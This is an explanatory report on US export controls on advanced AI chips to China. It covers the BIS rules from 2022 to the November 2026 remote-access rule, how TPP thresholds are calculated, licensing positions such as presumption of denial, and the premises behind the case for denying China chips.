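# US chip export controls on China and the conditions for loosening them

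## What the chip controls cover and how they came about

The US chip export controls on China limit Chinese companies' access to the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issued the first of these rules in October 2022 and has revised them every year since, under one Democratic and one Republican president. They restrict a small class of data-centre chips, the machines for making advanced chips and, since November 2026, the renting of computing power from data centres in third countries. They do not cover most chips, and the processors in phones, cars and laptops still go to China in huge numbers, mostly without a licence.

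### Why AI depends on a few kinds of chip

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by running text or images through it, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, adjusting the numbers slightly and repeating the process. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. An ordinary computer's central processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video game images, does thousands at once. Today's AI chips are GPUs or closely related chips. Running a trained model takes the same arithmetic, so the same chips can do both jobs. People in the field call the amount of calculation available "compute", and leading developers get it by connecting tens of thousands of chips or more.

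Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs the ones that most AI developers use, and AMD is its nearest rival on the open market. Both are in California, and neither owns a chip factory, so they send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. The finished product also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Almost all of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

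US export controls can apply to a chip that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese data centre without ever entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US jurisdiction extends to certain foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used American technology, software or tools, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). TSMC relies on American design software and machines, so it cannot lawfully ship a controlled AI chip to China without a US licence.

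### Licences, lists and country groups

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. The exporter applies to BIS and states what the item is, who will receive it (the end user) and how it will be used (the end use). Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review the application and approve it, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The rules tell reviewers whether to apply a presumption of denial, which means refusing unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason, or case-by-case review, which means judging each application on its merits. For some goods BIS offers a licence exception, which lets a company ship without an individual licence if it meets certain terms.

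An export can need a licence because of the item and its destination, or because of who will receive it. The destinations that matter most here are in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. The chip rules name Macau separately but treat it like a D:5 country.

The main list of recipients is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people whom US officials regard as a threat to national security or foreign policy. Sending them goods under US jurisdiction generally requires a licence, often even for items that other buyers in the same country can get without one. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned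 by listed firms, then suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year from November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a listed company's subsidiary does not automatically face its parent's restrictions.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send a controlled AI chip to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chip is going to a data centre in, say, Malaysia. During 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed this requirement, which left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did.

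BIS can do all this quickly, and can undo it quickly too. Congress gave it authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exempted its rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. Several of the rules described below took effect as "interim final rules", with public comment afterwards.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS sorts chips mainly by one number, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it in the October 2023 revision of the controls:

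TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Datasheet speeds already include this doubling, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips typically process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's number formats give different results, the highest one counts.

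Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a calculation if these fall in a regular pattern, which doubles the advertised speed. Engineers call this "sparse" performance. BIS counts only "dense" performance, with nothing skipped. NVIDIA's (2023) datasheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with the footnote "With sparsity". The dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Anyone who missed the footnote would get 31,664 and put the H200 in the wrong legal category.

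The same sum for four chips that come up again and again in the debate gives:

| Chip | Designer | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 296 | 2,368 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| MI325X | AMD | 2,614.9 | 20,919 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 4,500 | 36,000 |

The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. By TPP an H200 is worth 6.7 of them, and a B200 about 15. (The H200 figure is for the main version. NVIDIA also sells a slower one, the H200 NVL, which works out at 13,364.)

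TPP has a weakness as a measure because it leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100 but is a better chip, because it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80 and moves data in and out of that memory at 4.8 terabytes per second rather than 3.35. Memory speed matters a great deal for running large models, because the processor is often idle until data arrives. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has memory nearly as fast as the H200's, so its TPP understates how well it runs large models.

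### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first rule on 7 October 2022. A year later, it wrote that the rule was meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Its concern about AI was that developers could use advanced chips to train models, which others could use to improve the design and use of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to interfere unduly with ordinary trade. When companies complained that they had had no time to prepare, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

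The 2022 rule restricted China's access to AI chips and the computers that contain them. It also restricted the machines China would need to make advanced chips itself, which come from suppliers such as Applied Materials in California. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell such machines too, so Washington has pressed both governments to adopt matching limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2024 rule that domestic production is another way for China to get the same chips. Refusing to sell chips to China achieves less if Chinese factories can make them instead, and much of the argument over loosening the controls is about how soon they could. This report focuses on the chip controls and covers the machine controls mostly because they affect China's ability to replace the chips it can't buy.

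In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. In response, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for China, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. The H800 kept the H100's full speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

The revision of October 2023 closed that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. It dropped the link-speed test. From 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip fell into the most restricted class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only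 the parts made with advanced transistors. BIS added this measure to stop buyers getting round the TPP limit by ordering more, smaller chips that together did the same work.

Below that class, BIS created a second for chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. It covered chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could send these to China under a licence exception after notifying BIS and giving it 25 days to object. Nvidia's next response was the H20, which met neither test. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the first test's minimum. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 required by the second test.

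The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to more countries, after BIS saw reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using chips in data centres abroad. The change was meant to hinder diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules do not allow. BIS also asked cloud-computing companies to comment on possible rules for remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who does not own or hold them, and wrote such a rule three years later.

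In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory because, it said, advanced AI models and supercomputers need it and could help with military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The restriction affects Chinese chip designers most, since they have to buy the memory separately to build rivals to Nvidia's products. The same rule tightened the controls on chipmaking machines. BIS said this was aimed at the Chinese government's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which it linked to China's goal of having a world-class military by 2049.

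A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for trusted countries and companies, and would also have controlled some AI models. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a trade-law summary, described the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while leaving it open to buyers who accepted security terms. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after industry and US allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

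In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was still below every published TPP limit. The order covered any chip with memory or links as fast as the H20's. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sales stopped, but in July the government reversed itself and promised licences. Nvidia later agreed to give the government a share of the revenue in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, a purpose quite different from those BIS had given in 2022 and 2023.

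A larger loosening followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to sell the H200 to China with case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets conditions on supply, security and testing. The same review and conditions apply to other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is 81 points below the TPP ceiling, and Nvidia's B200 is far above it. BIS justified the change by the need to maintain American technological superiority and secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. The revision changed only how BIS reviews applications. The 2023 thresholds stayed the same, so an H200 still needs a licence, and its TPP is still 3.3 times the level at which BIS had placed chips in the class of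 greatest concern.

The most recent rule goes the other way. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought in a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and the other D:5 countries. It also required licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting over a network what they may not buy outright, and from using it to train advanced models that could serve military or intelligence ends. (Readers of the text will find "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier rules have "AI". An executive order changed the term.)

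The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) linked the resignation to scrutiny of Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The range of things the controls cover has grown from chips and machines to memory and rented compute. But the trend does not hold for the H200, a chip that Chinese companies had a better legal chance of buying in 2026 than in 2024.

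### The position in early December 2026

Licence applications to export the B200 to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial. Exporters can apply for case-by-case review for the H200 and MI325X, but only when shipping them from the United States to a user in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. Under the remote-access rule, data centres abroad now also need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. High-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines remain controlled. The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January, and BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January. Many members of Congress think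 the controls are too weak. The House has passed its own bill on remote access, and senators have proposed further limits.

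## The difference between a ban, a presumption of denial and a conditional licence

US law requires a licence to sell AI chips to China, and for the most powerful chips BIS normally refuses to give one, a policy known as a presumption of denial. News reports often call the controls a ban, which is imprecise for most of the rules. For a Chinese company that wants to buy B200s this month, the result is the same as under a ban. A ban and a presumption of denial differ in who can lift them and how quickly. In January 2026 BIS ended the presumption of denial for the H200 with a single rule and no vote in Congress, which it could not have done if a statute had banned the sale.

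### Five positions, from strictest to loosest

| Position | Who decides | Burden of proof | How fast it can change | What a refused buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in statute | Congress | Nobody can apply, so there is nothing to prove | It takes a new Act, unless the statute allows a waiver | Lobby Congress |
| Presumption of denial | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy departments | The exporter must show an exceptional reason | BIS can issue a new rule that takes effect the same day | Ask the exporter to contest the refusal within BIS |
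| Case-by-case review | BIS, with the same departments | The exporter must show that the sale meets the terms, and officials need a reason to refuse | As above, and BIS can also revoke licences already issued | Ask the exporter to contest the refusal or offer better terms |
| Licence exception for approved buyers | BIS approves the buyer, and the exporter checks each sale | The buyer, once, when it seeks approval | BIS can remove a buyer or end the exception | Have the exporter apply for an ordinary licence |
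| No licence | The exporter | The government, if it alleges a violation | BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter | Try another seller |

Statutory bans tend to last. In 1990, after the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress suspended export licences to China for weapons and police equipment, and the suspension is still in force. But the president can waive it in the national interest, and presidents did so repeatedly in the 1990s so that Chinese rockets could launch American satellites. No statute bans AI chip sales to China, though the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would put some limits into law.

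Under a presumption of denial, a company may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal. BIS first tells the applicant that it intends to refuse and why, and allows 20 days for a reply. After a refusal, the applicant can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who runs BIS, so the agency in effect reviews its own decision. The courts offer little help, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of agency decisions and leaves little beyond constitutional claims. The applicant is usually the seller, so a Chinese buyer has to rely on Nvidia or a server maker to contest a refusal, and those companies have other business with BIS to consider.

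Case-by-case review removes the starting presumption without promising approval. Officials could still refuse every application, just as they can approve one under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review is a way of judging applications, and a conditional licence is one possible result, although people often treat the two as synonyms. Under a conditional licence, BIS allows the sale on stated terms, and a licence holder who breaks those terms breaks export law. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

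Where BIS approves buyers in advance, most of the checking happens before anyone orders a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened one such scheme to data centres in 2024. Exporters can skip the licence application when they sell to a foreign company with this status, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) explained. (Strictly, BIS treats the scheme as a separate kind of authorisation and not as a licence exception, but the effect on a sale is the same.)

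If a chip needs no licence, the exporter alone decides whether to sell it, though it must still turn away companies on the Entity List and certain military users. But BIS can write to a single company to require a licence for one of its products. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule.

The position on paper can also differ from the one in practice. BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule on the books for 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it. Its May 2026 guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies settled a practical question without changing any legal text. Beijing criticised the guidance, while lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

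### Limits on the chip, limits on the buyer, and payment

People who talk about selling chips to China "with conditions" can mean quite different things.

Some conditions limit a chip's speed, its memory or the number of units the seller may ship. These are the easiest to check, because an inspector can test a chip before it leaves and the buyer can't make it much faster afterwards. But a slow chip is just as useful to an army laboratory as to a hospital, and a buyer with enough slow chips can make up for some of the lost speed.

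Other conditions limit the buyer or the use. They most directly address the concern BIS stated in 2022 and 2023, that Chinese users would use the chips for military purposes. They are also the hardest to enforce, because the buyer can change how it uses the chips long after delivery. The H200 rule, published in the Federal Register, combines both types of condition. It caps shipments to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to American customers, excludes military users and requires the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users.

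A licence condition that requires a payment to the government is easy to verify, because accountants can count the money, but the payment doesn't show who has the chips or what they are doing with them.

### The H20: a slower chip, a letter and a 15% share

Nvidia could at first sell the H20 to ordinary commercial buyers in China without a licence or any promise about its use, because the rules limited only the chip itself. BIS stopped these sales with a letter dated 9 April 2025 and published no rule. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

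The terms of the July reversal became public in August. Nvidia and AMD, whose comparable chip was the MI308, had agreed to give the government a reported 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. President Trump told reporters he had asked for 20% and settled for 15%. Later that month, Nvidia told investors officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

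The government's 15% share of $1 billion in H20 sales would be $150 million, whether the chips went to a shopping app or to a weapons designer. The H20 had the same speed and memory as in April, and it could still end up in the Chinese supercomputer that officials had cited as their reason for stopping it. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's argument about dependence on American technology. But then that argument has to justify the sale, and the 15% adds nothing to it. A levy might put off a few buyers by raising the price, though probably not many when chips are scarce. It also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, because its income rises with every sale.

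The deal was also legally questionable, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. For the H200, the administration switched to a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, which makes the charge an import tax.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, caps and security duties

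The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied several of these licensing policies at once, depending on the country. It kept the presumption of denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries, whatever the quantity, and created a licence exception for 18 allies and partners. Exporters to all other countries would have needed a licence. These countries included EU members such as Poland and Portugal, which helps to explain why allies protested. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS planned to review these applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached a set allocation of chips, and under a policy of denial after that.

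The allocation was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H200s, so an application's chances could depend on how much other companies in the same country had already bought. A Malaysian university that would probably have succeeded by applying early could have failed with the same plans two years later if local cloud companies had used up the allocation.

Buyers could avoid the cap in two main ways. An exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s. Larger companies could apply to become validated end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's answers for exporters explained that a company's licensed chips counted against its host country's allocation until it gained validated status, when it would receive its own allocation. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to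 build data centres almost anywhere. Companies from other countries not under an arms embargo could get approval for particular locations.

In return, these companies took on security duties, which began on 15 January 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. So the rule limited quantities but eased the limit for buyers who accepted its conditions, and it required no payment.

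It also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exporters would have needed permission to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those that took 10^26 or more calculations to train. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

BIS never enforced the system, so it is unknown whether the caps would have held or the security duties would have stopped diversion. BIS formally repealed nearly all of it in November 2026 but, as Morrison Foerster noted, kept an exception for chip manufacturing and, more importantly, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

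### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

Before this rule, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad without anyone needing a licence. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to a law firm's alert, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this view, a developer in Shenzhen who trained a model on H100s in Malaysia was receiving calculations rather than goods.

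The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips. Morrison Foerster explain that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the combined TPP of all the chips involved) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or with a parent there. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is useful shorthand but not how the rule works legally.

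In export law, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The requirement also covers changes of use. A data centre in Thailand might buy chips to serve Japanese customers, then rent them to a Chinese company a year later. If the rental takes it over the threshold, it needs a licence, even though the original sale was lawful and the chips never leave the building.

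**The threshold in chips.** With the TPP figures given earlier, the threshold works out as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

These chips usually come eight to a server, so a data centre could reach the threshold with about 95 H200 servers or 42 B200 servers, which is small by the industry's standards. At 16-bit precision and 40% of their theoretical speed, a fairly typical rate, 758 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 calculations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control models at that point. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

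BIS counts "linked" data centres together, because even a low threshold would do little if an operator could split a large job between buildings. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If two sites each rent 500 H200s to Chinese companies, each provides 7.9 million TPP and is below the threshold by itself. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. An operator with many sites may now want to keep its Chinese customers on separate systems. Sites without such links still count separately, so a Chinese company could rent small amounts in many places. That would suit running models better than training them, since training a large model needs fast connections between the chips.

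Under the rule, data centres that were already above the threshold "face future export restrictions" if they continue existing services without a licence after the 90-day deadline, 17 February 2027. This mainly threatens their supply of new chips, which is serious for businesses that have to keep replacing them. Exporters have until 21 December to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way.

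Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt. This exemption depends only on what the chips are used for. Like other conditions on use, it requires someone to check compliance, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

The separate requirement for the five added countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) applies regardless of the final customer. It excludes buyers and users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company building in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exclusion applies only to the country requirement, and according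 to Morrison Foerster it does not allow an American-owned data centre to rent to Chinese companies above the threshold. Commerce has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules.

Large-scale renting previously needed no licence, but the rule now subjects it to case-by-case review. Renting a chip like the B200 is still less restricted than buying one.

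### Arguments over the remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the main argument for the rule, which is that it brings remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. The scale of remote access is another argument. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could have reached 32% by 2027. About two-thirds of that overseas demand goes to South-east Asia, which would explain the choice of four of the five added countries.

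Operators do not publish their tenants, so the exact amount of business at stake is unknown. Garcia Herrero's central estimate is that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. The region's data centres have received $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and local banks are the largest known group of lenders. Much of the cost could therefore fall on countries that the policy does not target. The Singapore government was assessing the impact within a day of the announcement, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom.

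The first effects came quickly. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also reported that Nvidia had told partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-east Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans. The total mixes delays with cancellations after barely two weeks, so it is better evidence of confusion than of lasting loss. Some of that business may return once operators know whether they can get licences.

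Lawyers have focused on what BIS has the legal authority to do. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. That will worry operators who relied on the 2009 opinion. The firm also suggests that companies raise the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before comments close in January. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

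This reflects doubt about whether BIS has clear authority over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many people see as a gap in its powers. The Remote Access Security Act would fill it by letting BIS regulate access over a network directly, rather than through the chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give BIS a power rather than impose a statutory ban, so BIS would still choose between refusing, licensing and exempting access.

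Another objection concerns who wrote the rule. According to BIS's own press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Outside authorship doesn't make a rule bad, but BIS's staff have to answer exporters' questions about it and decide on the applications.

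Those decisions will determine how strict the rule is. Garcia Herrero lists American licence approvals for Chinese tenants among the early signs to watch. If BIS refuses nearly all applications, large-scale renting will be about as hard as buying a B200. If it approves most, the rule will amount to a registration scheme with lengthy paperwork. BIS can switch between these approaches without publishing anything.

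## The case for denying China advanced chips, premise by premise

BIS needs a reason to refuse sales that both the buyer and the seller want. The usual case for refusing has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute limits what Chinese developers can build and how many people can use it.
2. Stronger Chinese AI would add to the military or strategic danger facing the United States and its allies, and nobody can reliably keep chips sold to civilians out of military use.
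3. The controls reduce the compute that China gets.
4. China cannot soon replace the missing chips with its own.

Therefore denial is worth its cost in lost sales, friction with allies and a protected market for Chinese chipmakers.

The premises are all matters of degree. The case for controls would be much weaker if they cut China's compute by a tenth than if they cut it by two-thirds, even if the other premises were all true.

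### What a shortage of compute does to Chinese AI

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's compute. According to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from the Berlin think tank MERICS, even the vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents China's own chip industry, has said that importing advanced chips can relieve the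 pressure on AI research. These statements are more credible because they were awkward to make when Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

Demand for Nvidia's products is consistent with this. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. That averages under $12,000 a card, far less than an H200 costs, so many of the cards must be cheaper products. Expressions of interest also may not lead to orders.

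Measures differ on how far the shortage has held Chinese models back. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind and described a widening gap, though The Decoder noted that independent measurements showed a roughly constant one. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March.

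These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can represent months of work. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed models. That was a gap of eight points on its index, or roughly 5% of GPT-5.2 Pro's score of about 152. Months are the more useful unit here because the question is how long the United States has a capability before China does.

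A harder objection is that the gap between Chinese and American models is too small for compute to matter much. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it takes a little over two years to grow sevenfold, which is roughly the American lead in compute. If compute alone determined the gap, Chinese models would be about two years behind, but they are seven months behind.

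Efficient training explains some of the difference. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, when leading American developers were using clusters many times larger. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count of chips inside China leaves out. Some also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, better checks on customers' accounts might protect the American lead more cheaply than chip controls.

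Supporters of denial can reply that a company using either method still needs chips to answer its users and run experiments, which is where Lin said the shortage hurt. Developers publish many of their efficiency gains, and an American company with more compute can use them too. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a follower keep up but can't by itself put that follower ahead.

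That reply is more convincing about deployment and research than about the quality of the best Chinese model. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. With so much less private investment, most Chinese developers would probably lag somewhat even if they could buy any chip they liked.

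### Whether civilian chips reach the military

The best recent evidence on military access comes from *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from C4ADS, a Washington research group that works from public records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. They got the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials, so a seller who checked only the first buyer's name would have missed the institution receiving the chips. This supports the claim that civilian and military supply are hard to separate.

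Fifty-six chips is a tiny quantity, though, enough to fill seven servers. Even if all of them were B200s, they would add up to 2 million TPP, a sixth of what the new remote-access rule lets an overseas data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Kondi covers only six months, and only documents that name the chip, so the true number is certainly higher. But the records don't show what the institutions did with the chips, and a defence tie doesn't mean that an institution used them for weapons.

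Older evidence has similar strengths and limits. *Silicon Twist* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, and American companies had designed nearly all of them. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The public record shows that Chinese military researchers want American chips and models and can get some of them. It contains little about the military training AI models on a large scale, or about any weapon that works better as a result. American intelligence agencies may know more.

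Critics of denial can argue that the military needs too few chips for controls to stop it. An army that needs 56 chips, or 5,000, will get them under any controls proposed so far, because China already has the equivalent of millions and Beijing can give the military priority. Software that guides a missile or identifies ships in a satellite photograph can run on modest hardware. On this view, refusing Alibaba half a million chips would hurt the company badly but barely affect the army.

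The danger lies more in the general models that Chinese civilian companies train than in the army's own servers. A model that writes good software can also find weaknesses in other people's software, and a country with more compute can run more copies of it, whether to analyse intercepted messages or to attack networks. Once a Chinese company releases a model for download, the Chinese army can use it too. But the army can also download American open-weight models, so chip controls protect only what the best closed models can do beyond open ones, plus the advantage of running models on a huge scale.

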